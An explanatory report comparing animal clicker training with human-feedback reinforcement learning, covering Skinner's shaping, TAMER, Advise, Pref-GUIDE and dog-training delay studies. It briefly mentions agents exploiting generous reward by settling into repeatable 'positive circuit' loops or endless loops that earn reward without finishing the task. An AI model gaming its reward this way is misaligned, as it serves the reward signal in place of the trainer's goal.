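# Lay trainers and learning agents: the errors that animal training predicts in human feedback

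## Training by reward, from animals to machines

Training by reward changes what a learner does by controlling what follows its behaviour. A dog that gets food whenever it sits will sit more often. Psychologists developed the method with dogs, rats and pigeons between the late nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, and computer scientists later applied it to programs and robots. In the simplest version for machines, a person watches a program and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. Software turns each press into a number, and the program shifts towards behaviour that brings higher numbers.

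Almost anybody can train this way, but it is easy to do badly. Animal trainers know the common mistakes and how each one affects a dog. If a program learns from reward roughly as a dog does, the same mistakes should harm its training in the same ways. Researchers can check this because they have since watched many untrained people, often recruited online, teach programs.

### Skinner's instructions for amateurs

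In 1951 the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *How to Teach Animals*, told readers of *Scientific American* how to train a pet at home. They needed a hungry animal and food in pieces so small that thirty or forty would hardly dull its appetite.

Skinner started with the *reinforcer*, an event that makes the behaviour it follows more likely to recur. Food works for a hungry dog, and so does a run outdoors. He preferred the word to "reward" because he thought people were less likely to misunderstand it. Only the effect on the behaviour counts. If a dog sits no more often after a week of biscuits, the biscuits have not reinforced sitting, whatever the owner intended.

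Nobody can deliver food fast enough to rely on it alone. Skinner warned that a delay of even one second destroys much of its effect, so his trainer first establishes a *marker*, a signal that the animal has learned to connect with food and that pinpoints the rewarded behaviour. He suggested a cricket, a small toy that clicks. The trainer tosses the dog a few bits of food, no more than one or two a minute, and once the dog eats them readily, starts to click just before each toss. The click must come without warning, so the trainer does not reach for the food beforehand. Most dogs will begin to beg and jump up at this stage, so the trainer clicks only when the dog has turned away. The marker is ready when the dog responds to the click by going straight to where the food lands.

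Skinner's example was teaching a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer may not touch the dog, talk to it or draw its attention to the cupboard. If the dog just sits there, the trainer clicks for any movement, however slight. Once the dog is moving about, the trainer clicks only when it turns towards the cupboard. Soon the dog faces the cupboard most of the time, and the trainer then clicks only for a step towards it. When the dog is standing close, the trainer clicks for any head movement that brings its nose nearer to the handle, until the nose touches it. Skinner thought that even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes.

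This is *shaping*, which means rewarding successively closer approximations to a target behaviour. The *criterion* is the standard a behaviour must currently meet to earn the click, and much of the trainer's skill lies in knowing when to change it. If the trainer waits too long for the first step towards the cupboard, the dog may stop facing it. Skinner advised going back to rewarding the dog for facing the cupboard.

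The facing disappears through *extinction*, the weakening of a learned behaviour when its reward stops. Trainers also use extinction on purpose. Skinner told his readers to stop rewarding the nose touch and wait until the dog gave it up before teaching the next trick. But every time a trainer raises the criterion, some extinction occurs, because behaviour that earned a click a minute ago now earns nothing. Rosales-Ruiz (2007), in *Teaching Dogs the Clicker Way*, argues that a good trainer minimises this by keeping the steps easy enough that the dog still earns rewards at a high rate.

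A *contingency* is the dependence of a reward on a particular behaviour, often in a particular situation. Skinner explained how to teach a pigeon to tell playing cards apart by giving it grain for pecking a diamond and nothing for pecking a club. The trainer could speed up learning by turning off the light for half a minute after each wrong peck, as a mild punishment. The bird learns to peck only the diamonds. The same contingency, applied to two cards printed PECK and DON'T PECK, makes a pigeon appear to read.

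Skinner held that the experimenter's skill limits such training as much as the animal's does. His laboratory had built devices that rewarded consistently without taxing the experimenter's patience. Rosales-Ruiz goes further and blames a learner's errors on the teaching: a poor analysis of the behaviour, steps that come too fast, or a missing preliminary step. That is too strong as a general rule, since animals differ, but it explains why people in this tradition have catalogued trainers' mistakes so thoroughly.

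### How Skinner came to shape by hand

Peterson concludes in *The World's First Look at Shaping* that Skinner had not shaped by hand any of the behaviour he published before 1943. His rats pressed levers, and the apparatus delivered the rewards. In a 1937 paper, Skinner gave the impression that he had trained rats by rewarding one approximation after another. Some forty years later he admitted that he had not, but said "I was sure it could be done".

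*Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), Skinner's account, describes a plan during the Second World War to steer missiles with pigeons, which would sit in the nose and peck at an image of the target. The food company General Mills supported the work, and Skinner moved into the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill with Norman Guttman and Keller Breland, a graduate student. The birds were good at the task, and one kept an imaginary missile aimed at a street crossing on an aerial map for five minutes, but the armed forces never used them.

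One day in 1943, while they waited for a decision from the government, the three men tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. According to *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, by the animal trainer Karen Pryor, Skinner detached the switch of the automatic feeder and worked it himself. He pressed it when the bird looked at the ball, then when it touched the ball, then when it pecked harder. Very soon the pigeon was knocking the ball all over the compartment. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022), Skinner recalled that the result "amazed us" and that Breland gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially.

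The new element was a person operating the switch. A feeder wired to a lever releases food immediately every time the lever is pressed. A person can reward behavior that a lever can't register, such as a glance or a half-turn, but can also be late, bored or soft-hearted.

According to Peterson, the 1951 article was the first in print to use the word "shaping" and to describe a clicker as a marker. Peterson also suspects that Skinner had never trained a dog when he wrote it. To test him, *LOOK* magazine reporter Joseph Roddy soon brought a young Dalmatian called Agnes to Harvard and asked Skinner to make her run up the wall. Skinner did it in twenty minutes, using the photographer's flash as his marker after pairing it with cubes of beef. He taped stripes to the wall to judge how high she went.

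Peterson credits some of this to luck. Dalmatians jump by nature, and the stripes, which Skinner had put up to guide his own eye, probably gave Agnes something to aim at. So the photographs support Skinner's method better than they support his claim that all normal dogs learn this way with about equal ease. The method has lasted, and *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* lists its uses in zoos and similar places, including drawing blood from grizzly bears and getting antelopes to walk into crates.

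### The learning agent

By the 1970s many psychologists had lost interest in pigeons, but Richard Sutton, who studied psychology and went into computing, had not. In the late 1970s, he and Andrew Barto set out to build a program that would explore its surroundings as a rat or pigeon does (Crair, 2025, *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*). The program needed search, to try different actions, and memory, to connect an action with the situation in which it had been rewarded. They called the approach reinforcement learning. "It's basically instrumental learning," Sutton told Crair, using an older psychological term for learning from consequences.

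A *learning agent* is a program or robot that chooses actions and changes its choices based on feedback. Its *state* is its situation as far as it can detect it, such as a robot's position in a room or the arrangement of pieces on a board. At each step, the agent takes one of the available *actions*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. For example, a policy for Skinner's card-reading pigeon would have two entries, one for diamonds and one for clubs.

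In most reinforcement learning the reward comes from the task. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, in Crair's example, received +1 for every game of Go it won and −1 for every game it lost. The agent learns to choose actions that make its total reward large, with later rewards usually counting for less. The total has this form:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If γ is 0.99, it still counts about nine tenths as much, and if γ is 0, the agent takes only the next reward into account.

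A win at the end of a long game does not show which moves contributed to it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which past actions a reward was for. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Animals face the same problem, and trainers use the marker to make it easier for them.

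A person can supply the reward in place of a score. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe a trainer who watches an agent and responds with push-buttons, a spoken "yes" or "no", or anything else that a computer can convert into a positive or negative number, called the *human reward*. In their design the task supplies no reward, so the trainer alone determines what counts as good behaviour. They argue that this removes most of the credit assignment problem, because an attentive trainer can judge a move by where it is likely to lead and respond soon after it, leaving only the last few actions to share the credit. This argument depends heavily on the trainer's attention, and many errors in animal training are lapses of attention or timing.

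### Two meanings of "shaping"

The word "shaping" causes confusion because in machine learning it often has a second meaning, *reward shaping*, which is adding extra reward to a task's own reward so that the agent learns faster. *Reward Engineering*, a set of university lecture slides, defines the reward used for learning as the external reward plus a weighted extra term. Reward shaping doesn't require a person to raise a criterion or even to be present.

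Sometimes a person supplies the extra term. Knox and Stone mention Thomaz and Breazeal's agent, which learned in a virtual kitchen from the sum of human reward and the kitchen's own reward. Anyone who praised that agent was taking part in reward shaping, whether or not they demanded more of it as it improved.

Knox and Stone say that they use the word "shaping" as animal trainers do, but the usage has loosened. Knox's later thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward*, defines "interactive shaping" as a person watching an agent and delivering feedback signals. The definition doesn't mention successive approximations, so it would include a trainer who applied one fixed standard from start to finish, which Skinner would not have called shaping. In this report, "shaping" has Skinner's meaning except in the term "reward shaping".

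### Who the trainers are

A *lay trainer* is a person without expertise in training or machine learning who gives feedback to an animal or agent. First-time dog owners and people who sign up online for a short experiment are lay trainers. The term excludes professional dog trainers and graduate students in machine learning who test agents.

The designers of these agents had lay trainers in mind from the beginning. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) wanted "everyday (non-technical)" people to be able to teach new tasks, and they also called their approach clicker training. They argued that lay people could do this because criticism is easier than demonstration. Few people can fly a helicopter, but many can see when one is flying badly. In their Tetris trials, agents with human trainers cleared more than fifty lines a game by the end of the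 third game, when several programs that learned alone had cleared none. They also listed guesses about how people give reward, which they said nobody had yet tested in experiments.

Live training of this kind involves one person and one agent. The trainer sees what the agent does next and can correct a mistake with the following key press. Chatbot developers have mostly gathered feedback differently. As Crair explains, they ask people to rate a program's output and then use the ratings as goals in further training. Many people contribute, and a rater may never see how their rating affected the program. Developers often first fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts what feedback a person would give, and then train the program on its predictions.

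The errors in human feedback to machines are likely to differ from those in animal training. A late rating does little harm if it stays attached to the answer it was for. But raters may disagree with each other, a problem that doesn't arise for a dog with a single owner.

### The errors, and why a prediction may fail

Animal training and the agent studies between them suggest the following errors:

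- A reward that comes late, or too early, can strengthen whatever the learner happens to be doing when it arrives.
- A reward that follows a behaviour only by chance may strengthen it all the same, which is *accidental reinforcement*, and the result can be *superstitious behaviour* like the side-to-side hop of a pigeon that Skinner (1992) fed once a minute whatever it did.
- Praise that comes too freely can make it pay to put off finishing the task, and an agent may settle into a *positive circuit*, a repeatable loop of actions that earns more reward than punishment each time round.
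- A criterion that rises too fast leaves the learner without reward, while one that never rises gives it no reason to improve.
- A trainer who grows tired, or is satisfied and stops responding, may undo the lesson through extinction.
- Attention can reward the very behaviour the trainer dislikes, as when a child learns to shout because its mother answers only shouts.
- Many raters with different standards may reward the same behaviour one day and punish it the next.

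A prediction from animals can fail because the agent's update rule, the step that turns a reward into a changed policy, has no counterpart in the animal. A dog that stops getting food for touching the cupboard will stop touching it. Knox and Stone's agent makes no update when the trainer is silent, because they reasoned that the trainer might be distracted or might have left, content with the result. Silence alone therefore cannot extinguish what the agent has learned. A program that counted silence as a reward of zero could lose the behaviour much as the dog does, even with the same trainer, so predictions have to be made separately for each algorithm.

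Skinner's dog touches the handle only while it is hungry, so an owner who rewards it too generously will eventually fill it up and end the session. Numerical rewards also differ from food in that an agent never becomes full, so too much praise could do more damage to a program than to a pet. This is an inference from how the two learners work and needs testing.

The prediction can also fail because people may not reward an agent the way they reward a dog. A trainer at a keyboard has no food to run out of and no begging to put up with. Knox and colleagues suspected that trainers' standards change during a session, rising when the agent does better than expected and falling when the trainer gets bored. If people do raise their standards without being told to, a criterion that never rises will be a rare problem in practice, however much it could harm an agent.

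## How an agent turns approval into behaviour

When a trainer presses the reward key, the learning agent receives a number, usually +1, and the agent's designer has to decide how the agent uses it. The agent can add the number to later rewards, like points in a game, treat it as a score for what it has just done, or treat it as evidence, possibly mistaken, that its last action was the right one. Each choice needs its own update rule, and a trainer's mistake harms learning differently under each.

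Suppose a robot comes down a corridor to a junction, where it can turn left, go straight or turn right. Each run ends once it has chosen, and the next starts back in the corridor. All its estimates start at zero. On the first run it happens to turn left, and the trainer presses the reward key once.

### Adding the reward up: Q-learning

*Q-learning* is a standard method of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a number, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. The number estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step the agent corrects the estimate by this rule, as Najar and Chetouani (2020) give it in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*:

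Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any action there. The term in brackets is the gap between the action's value based on this new evidence and the old estimate. The *learning rate*, α, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets what fraction of this gap the agent closes.

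The software can use a person's signal as the reward r, or add it to a reward from the task. Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen agent used the sum. Knox and Stone mention another early case, Cobot, a program that ran in the online social world LambdaMOO and used members' approval as ordinary reward.

With a learning rate of 0.5, the press raises the robot's value for turning left from 0 to 0.5. The run is over, so there is no next state to add to this value. The other two values stay at 0. If the robot always takes the action with the highest value, it turns left the next time it reaches the junction. Most Q-learning agents leave some room for trying other actions, and one common way is to choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its value (the *softmax* rule). The robot then has a 45% chance of turning left and a 27% chance of taking each of the other two ways.

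On the second run, the robot goes forward along the corridor, gets no reward, and arrives at a junction where one action is now worth 0.5. If γ is 0.9, the rule raises the value of going forward in the corridor to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23, even though nobody has rewarded the robot there. Najar and Chetouani point out that feedback used in this way has effects beyond the last action. Q-learning can learn a whole route from a single reward at the end because value travels backwards like this, but a mistaken reward also raises the value of the actions that led to it.

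Consistent feedback therefore matters a good deal. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Pilarski and others used a related algorithm that also sums reward. The trainer could give +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counted as zero. The agent learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it was not.

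### Scoring the last action: TAMER

Knox and Stone thought the agent did not need to add up future rewards, because an attentive trainer already considers an action's later effects when judging it. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), therefore treats each piece of feedback as a label on recent behaviour. The agent fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), to predict the human reward for taking action a in state s, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

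At each step the software collects whatever the trainer has pressed since the last one. If there is a signal, h, it works out the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjusts the model to make the error smaller. In the version that Knox and Stone tested, a list of numbers called *features*, f, describes the state and the action, and the prediction is the sum of the features multiplied by a list of weights, w. The update is

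w ← w + step size × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × f

This rule uses neither γ nor the next state. When actions come too fast for a person to judge one by one, TAMER spreads the credit for a press over the last few steps.

If the robot stores a separate prediction for each action and uses a step size of 0.5, the press raises Ĥ for turning left from 0 to 0.5, as in Q-learning. TAMER's robot then turns left on every run, because its choice rule has no randomness. Its prediction for the corridor stays at zero, however often the robot passes through.

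Knox and Stone found that the trainer supplied enough exploration for an agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction. A good trainer punishes an unwanted action until its prediction drops below that of another action, which the agent then tries. They acknowledge that this fails when the trainer doesn't know about a good action. They also point out that the predictions need not be accurate. If Ĥ ranks the actions in each state as the trainer would, the agent behaves as the trainer wants, even if every prediction is too small.

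The features allow TAMER to learn from few presses. The Tetris agent described each placement of a piece by how it changed the board, so a reward for one placement raised the predictions for every placement that changed the board in a similar way. The effect of a mistaken press also spreads to similar situations, whereas Q-learning spreads an error back to the states that came before it. An agent that uses Q-learning with features spreads errors in both ways.

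### The tests of 2009

Knox and Stone tried TAMER on two computer tasks. The trainers received instructions but learned nothing about the algorithm or its features. In each task, at least a quarter of them could not program.

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Each practised on two agents before training a third from scratch, and the results come from that third agent. By its third game, it cleared an average of 65.89 lines a game. The best program that learned alone and also adjusted itself a little after each move cleared 5 lines in its third game and needed about 120 games to reach 50. Programs that learned by other means eventually did far better. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new players from the best of the old ones, reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get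 any better.

Nineteen people trained agents for Mountain Car, in which a car too weak to climb a hill has to rock back and forth in a valley to gather speed. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so nobody could judge single actions. Each person trained three agents for twenty attempts each, the first for practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with two versions of Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over twenty.

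On average, the human-trained agents beat the short-term version throughout. They beat the long-term version for the first five attempts, after which the two did about equally well. Agents trained by the best five trainers beat both versions throughout, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the long-term version. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen. Four people are too few to be sure, but their results don't suggest that a trainer needs to understand programming.

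The Tetris comparison is rough, because the figures for the other programs came from earlier publications with their own set-ups. Its main result, that the human-trained agent improved very quickly at first but reached a low peak, is too large for differences in set-up to explain. Knox and Stone concluded that well-tuned programs learning without a trainer reach a higher peak after many more attempts, and suggested relying on human reward early and on the task's reward later.

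### Weighing the evidence: policy shaping

A designer who turns human approval into reward must decide how many points "yes, that's right" is worth. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues objected that designers had been choosing this value by trial and error. When they added human reward to the task's reward for comparison, the best value was 100 points in a small version of Pac-Man and 1 point in a small version of the road-crossing game Frogger. Their own algorithm, Advise, uses the feedback to estimate how likely an action is to be the right one, without converting the feedback into points. They called the general approach *policy shaping* because the feedback acts directly on the policy.

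Advise assumes that each piece of feedback is correct with a fixed probability, C. For each action in each state the agent keeps Δ, the number of times the trainer has said "right" minus the number of times the trainer has said "wrong". If the odds were even at the start, the probability that the action is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. A trainer calls a right action "right" with probability C and a wrong action "right" with probability 1 − C. Each "right" therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" responses matters. If C is 0.7, one "right" multiplies the odds by 2.3. If C is 0.5, the feedback is random and the odds don't change. If C is 1, a single "wrong" rules the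 action out.

Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the trainer has one right action in mind for each state, so praise for one action counts against the others. An action's score is then C^Δ for its own labels, multiplied by (1 − C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δs. For the robot at the junction, with C at 0.7, turning left scores 0.7 and the other two actions score 0.3 each. The robot therefore has a 54% chance of turning left next time and a 23% chance of taking each of the others.

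The agent also learns from the task's own reward at the same time, which gives it a second probability for each action. Advise multiplies each action's two probabilities and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The robot has had no reward from the task yet, so its probability stays at 54%.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher, so they could set how often it responded and how often it was right. They scored each agent from 0, meaning no better than learning without a teacher, to 1, the highest possible total. With a teacher that always responded and was always right, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, and an agent that added the feedback to the task's reward scored 0.54. In Frogger the scores were 0.45 and 0.11. With a teacher that responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise was still ahead in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but slightly behind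 in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). In Frogger, the agent that added feedback to the reward could also end up in an endless loop whenever they made a piece of feedback worth more than one point.

An agent needs a value for C, but its designer rarely knows the true value. When the teacher was right 80% of the time and the agent assumed 55%, it learned barely faster than it would have without the teacher. Assuming 100% sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave an agent with a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

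*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers recruited on a university campus. They watched videos in which Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, and pressed one key if the action was correct or another if it was bad. The researchers gave each person's labels to Q-learning agents, set C to 0.7, and averaged the agents' scores over 1,000 games. On one board the agents scored 426 with no teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with people. On a harder board the scores were 354, 372 and 413.

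The agents learned faster from people than from the simulated teacher, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The simulated teacher judged moves by one winning strategy and marked down good moves that belonged to another, while people approved of several strategies. The agents eventually mastered both boards whatever the feedback, so human feedback did not raise their final level. The game also paused after each move, so the volunteers did not face a live trainer's problem of reacting in time.

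This version of Advise drops the assumption of a single right action, so an action without labels keeps a probability of 0.5. The robot would turn left with a probability of 41%. With the settings that Cederborg and colleagues used, one label has little effect. A difference of about half a point in the estimated values cancels a label of "right" given by mistake, and a single food pellet in their game was worth ten points.

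### One mistaken press

The table gives the probability that the robot turns left on its next visit to the junction in two cases. In the first, left is the wrong way, but the trainer presses the reward key by accident, notices the mistake, and punishes the robot the next time it turns left. In the second, left is the right way, and the trainer rewards it ten times but accidentally presses the punishment key the eleventh time. The figures follow from the update rules and settings above, using Griffith and colleagues' version of Advise.

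| What the trainer has done | Q-learning with softmax | TAMER | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded left once | 45% | 100% | 54% |
| Rewarded left once by accident, then punished it | 28% | 0% | 33% |
| Rewarded left ten times | 58% | 100% | 99.96% |
| Rewarded left ten times, then punished it by accident | 33% | 0% | 99.90% |

In Advise, one correct label exactly cancels one mistaken label, whichever comes first, and the robot goes back to choosing evenly among the three ways. In Q-learning and TAMER, the latest press counts for more than earlier ones, so the correction overshoots. After an accidental reward followed by a deliberate punishment, the value for left is −0.25, below where it started.

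The same weighting of recent feedback lets one late accidental punishment undo the earlier rewards. With a step size of 0.5, ten rewards bring the value for left close to 1 and one punishment takes it just below zero, so TAMER's robot abandons a turn that it had made correctly ten times. If the trainer is paying attention, the robot tries the other two ways, is punished for each, and returns to turning left. With a step size of 0.1, the ten rewards bring the value to 0.65 and the accident lowers it only to 0.49, so the robot keeps turning left. But a smaller step size also makes the agent slower to learn from a genuine correction.

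Q-learning has an extra problem in the corridor. By the time the trainer punishes the accidental left turn, the robot has already raised the value of going forward there to 0.23. The punishment applies only at the junction, so the corridor value falls gradually over later runs, to 0.11 on the next run and 0.06 on the one after. On a long route, an accident at the end can distort choices many steps earlier, and correcting them takes repeated trips.

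Advise handles the late accident best because it keeps a count of all the trainer's feedback. The count is an advantage only if mistakes are independent of each other, like slips of the finger, which average out over a long session. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who has misjudged an action once is probably more likely to misjudge it again. If a trainer wrongly believes that left is correct and rewards it ten times, Advise will treat the ten presses as independent evidence and estimate that left is almost certainly correct.

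### Which rule fits people

An agent learns well when the feedback means what its learning rule assumes. Zhang and colleagues cite MacGlashan and others, whose experiments with artificial feedback found that this match is critical to whether the algorithms settle on a good policy. Reviewers disagree about what some of the rules assume. The 2021 survey groups TAMER with methods that treat feedback as a forecast of future reward, and Advise with those that treat it as immediate reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) put TAMER under reward and described Advise as using direct labels on the policy. Both surveys give the same equations, which are a better guide than the categories.

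In the most recent classification, Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TAMER replaces the task's reward, while Advise and COACH guide the policy. COACH is a later method that treats feedback as a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour. Bahrpeyma lists no mathematical guarantee for TAMER or Advise, so the evidence for them is experimental. Bahrpeyma also says the main theoretical lesson of this work is that human feedback is not the kind of reward ordinary reinforcement learning assumes. If so, even when a person presses the keys carefully, Q-learning from those presses starts with the wrong assumption.

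### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Later work replaced TAMER's linear model with neural networks. Deep TAMER, which Warnell and others published in 2018, learned to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. Zhang and colleagues report that its agents ended up playing better than the people who trained them. This supports Knox and colleagues' argument that people can teach a task they perform badly themselves.

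Newer systems often combine two ways of using the signal. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) starts from GUIDE, a 2024 method in which a person continuously rates the agent on a scale from −1 to 1. While the person is present, the software adds the ratings to the task's reward, and the agent learns from the total. The software also trains a reward model on the ratings, and this model replaces the person after five or ten minutes. A mistake in the ratings can therefore do harm twice, first as reward and then as training data for the reward model.

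Ji and Chen studied ratings from 50 people in three games and found that the same person often gave very different scores to very similar behaviour. They attributed this to people changing their standards as the agent improves. The scores alone can't prove that, because inattention and late reactions would produce much the same variation.

Their remedy is to use the scores only for comparisons. The software takes ten ratings in a row, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair. The behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the two ratings are within 5% of the scale of each other, which counts as a tie. A reward model then learns to predict the preferences. If a trainer becomes stricter over ten minutes, both ratings in a pair fall by about the same amount, and the result of the comparison stays the same.

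This approach beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one of the games, a search for treasure. Ji and Chen then had the 50 separate reward models vote on each comparison. Agents trained on the result did best in every condition, and in two games they beat agents that learned from a reward designed by experts.

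Comparing ratings protects against changing standards better than against accidental errors. Because the window moves along one rating at a time, each rating is compared with up to nine neighbours on either side, so one badly mistaken rating can produce as many as eighteen mistaken preferences. This follows from the design, and Ji and Chen did not test it separately.

Other recent work also moves away from single scores. *CueLearner* (2025) learns from relative feedback, which it contrasts with TAMER's use of each press as a point estimate of what the trainer wants. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports promising results from combining scores with corrections, in which the person indicates what the robot should have done. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) returns to ratings, but applies them to whole stretches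 of behaviour. Its eight participants often gave different ratings to stretches that earned similar task rewards, which may reflect real preferences or inconsistency.

The same paper cites Muslimani and Taylor's review of algorithms, published between 2012 and 2024, that learn from human preferences. Researchers had tested fewer than half of them with anyone other than their authors. Simulated teachers make only the mistakes their programmers think of, so nobody knows how well many of these algorithms work when an ordinary person makes errors.

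A trainer may also never notice a mistake. Suppose the trainer at the junction accidentally rewards the wrong turn, left, once and then walks away. A dog would probably soon stop turning left. The Q-learning robot does much the same if silence counts as zero, because its value for left halves each time it turns left without a reward. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, so its robot turns left on every run from then on. An Advise robot keeps the mistaken label permanently, but a modest reward from the task for turning right will outweigh it. Animal trainers expect one stray reward to do little harm, which is correct for Q-learning, wrong for TAMER, and dependent for Advise on whether the task has its own reward.

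## Feedback that comes too late or too early

While a trainer sees, judges and responds to an action, the learner keeps acting. Skinner warned that a one-second delay destroys much of a reward's effect. He also advised against using a whistle as a marker, because the trainer has to draw breath before blowing it. If he was right about delay, owners who fumble for a biscuit should get poor results, and so should people training an agent that acts several times a second.

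### One second's delay in dogs

Some animals can learn with much longer delays. *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs* (Browne, 2015) cites experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food that came up to 32 seconds later, and pigeons learned to peck a key with delays of up to 30 seconds. But delays can make animals learn more slowly and respond less often. Rats do better if a tone sounds as soon as they respond, even when the food is just as late.

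Browne knew of no published experiment on what delayed reward alone does to a dog learning something new, so she ran one. Each dog was alone in a pen with two open boxes that smelled of food. When the dog put its head into the yellow box, it broke an infrared beam, and a feeder beeped and dropped a small cube of dog roll into a dish. Nothing happened when it put its head into the blue box. The dogs had already learned that the beep meant food, so it served as a marker. A computer controlled the delay, and the experimenter sat out of sight to avoid giving hints.

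Browne tested three groups of twenty dogs, and most dogs had up to two half-hour sessions. A dog counted as having learned if it used the yellow box ten times in a row with no more than five seconds between visits (six seconds in the groups with a delay), or if it kept up a steady rate for at least three minutes.

| Timing of the reward | Dogs that learned | Average time to learn | Responses per minute |
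|---|---|---|---|
| Beep and food at once | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 min 18 s | 15.9 |
| Beep and food one second late | 5 of 20 (25%) | 24 min 38 s | 9.8 |
| Beep at once, food one second late | 8 of 20 (40%) | 29 min 52 s | 11.2 |

The times cover only the dogs that passed the ten-visit test, and the response rates cover only the dogs that learned. Part of the fall in response rate comes from the waiting itself. A dog that responds 15.9 times a minute takes 3.8 seconds per visit, so an extra second of waiting would cut its rate to about 12.6 even if it had learned the task perfectly.

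A gap as large as 12 dogs against 5 would not often arise by chance, but a gap of 8 against 5 easily could. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a one-second delay does harm, but weak evidence that a marker undoes that harm. Browne also assigned dogs to groups according to how the equipment was set up at the time, which was less safe than assigning them at random.

Her follow-up strengthens the case against delay. She gave immediate food to the 27 dogs that had failed with delayed food, and 13 of them then learned the task, in under six minutes on average. Knowing the pen may have helped them, but they had already spent about an hour there without learning. Timing was not the only obstacle, since 8 of the 20 dogs that had immediate food from the start never learned either.

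Lord's *Dog Behaviour* (2012), an earlier thesis from the same university, reports similar results. Lord rewarded dogs for touching a wand with their noses. In all three of her studies, delaying the reward by two seconds slowed learning, and it stopped some dogs from learning at all. Skinner's claim holds up reasonably well for dogs, although "much of the effect" is vague enough to fit a wide range of results.

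### How quickly owners respond

Browne also filmed owners at dog training clubs as they gave 1,810 commands to sit or lie down. The dogs failed to respond to 44.20% of them. When a dog obeyed, praise came after 0.62 seconds on average and food after 0.98 seconds. Ordinary owners therefore give food after about the same delay that kept three quarters of the dogs in the second group from learning.

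Yet dogs do learn at clubs. To find out how, Browne filmed owners again and looked at what they did before giving deliberate feedback. In 75.26% of trials, the owner made some movement before the feedback, such as a hand gesture, on average 0.31 seconds after the dog responded. Browne suggests that these movements bridge the gap until the praise or food arrives. Skinner told trainers not to reach for the food early, but doing so may help an owner without a clicker, because the hand going to the pocket becomes the marker. This explanation is plausible, but Browne did not test it by asking owners to keep still.

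Her observations also don't show that slower owners have worse-trained dogs. Browne, Starkey and colleagues (2011), in *Timing of reinforcement during dog training*, looked for that link in an early analysis of seven owners from beginners' classes. The first reward came anywhere from immediately to more than five seconds after the response. Owners who took longer tended to have dogs that made more mistakes (r = 0.65), but with only seven owners the correlation was not statistically significant (P = 0.12). Wrong responses followed just 2% of commands, so the correlation may also rest on very few mistakes. Even a firm correlation would not show that slow rewards confuse dogs, because a dog's confusion could also make its owner slower to reward it.

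### Whether a clicker helps

The evidence that a clicker remedies delay is weaker than many professional trainers believe, although in principle it ought to help. In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021) trained shelter puppies with food alone, with a click followed by food, or with the spoken sound "chee" followed by food. In the first experiment, 89 puppies learned to sit for increasingly long periods. Those trained with food alone reached significantly longer sits than those that heard "chee", and the clicker group came in between, without differing significantly from either. The three methods did about equally well in two further experiments, in which puppies learned to touch a cone from increasing distances or to touch particular blocks in an array.

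Gilchrist and colleagues also review earlier work on other species, which is no more consistent. Food alone worked better than food with a marker in cats, worse in goats and equally well in horses.

These results count against the idea that a click has special power over dogs. They are weaker evidence about Skinner's reason for using one, because the trainer in the sitting experiment stood a step or two from the puppy with pieces of hot dog in a bag at her collar, which left little delay for a click to bridge.

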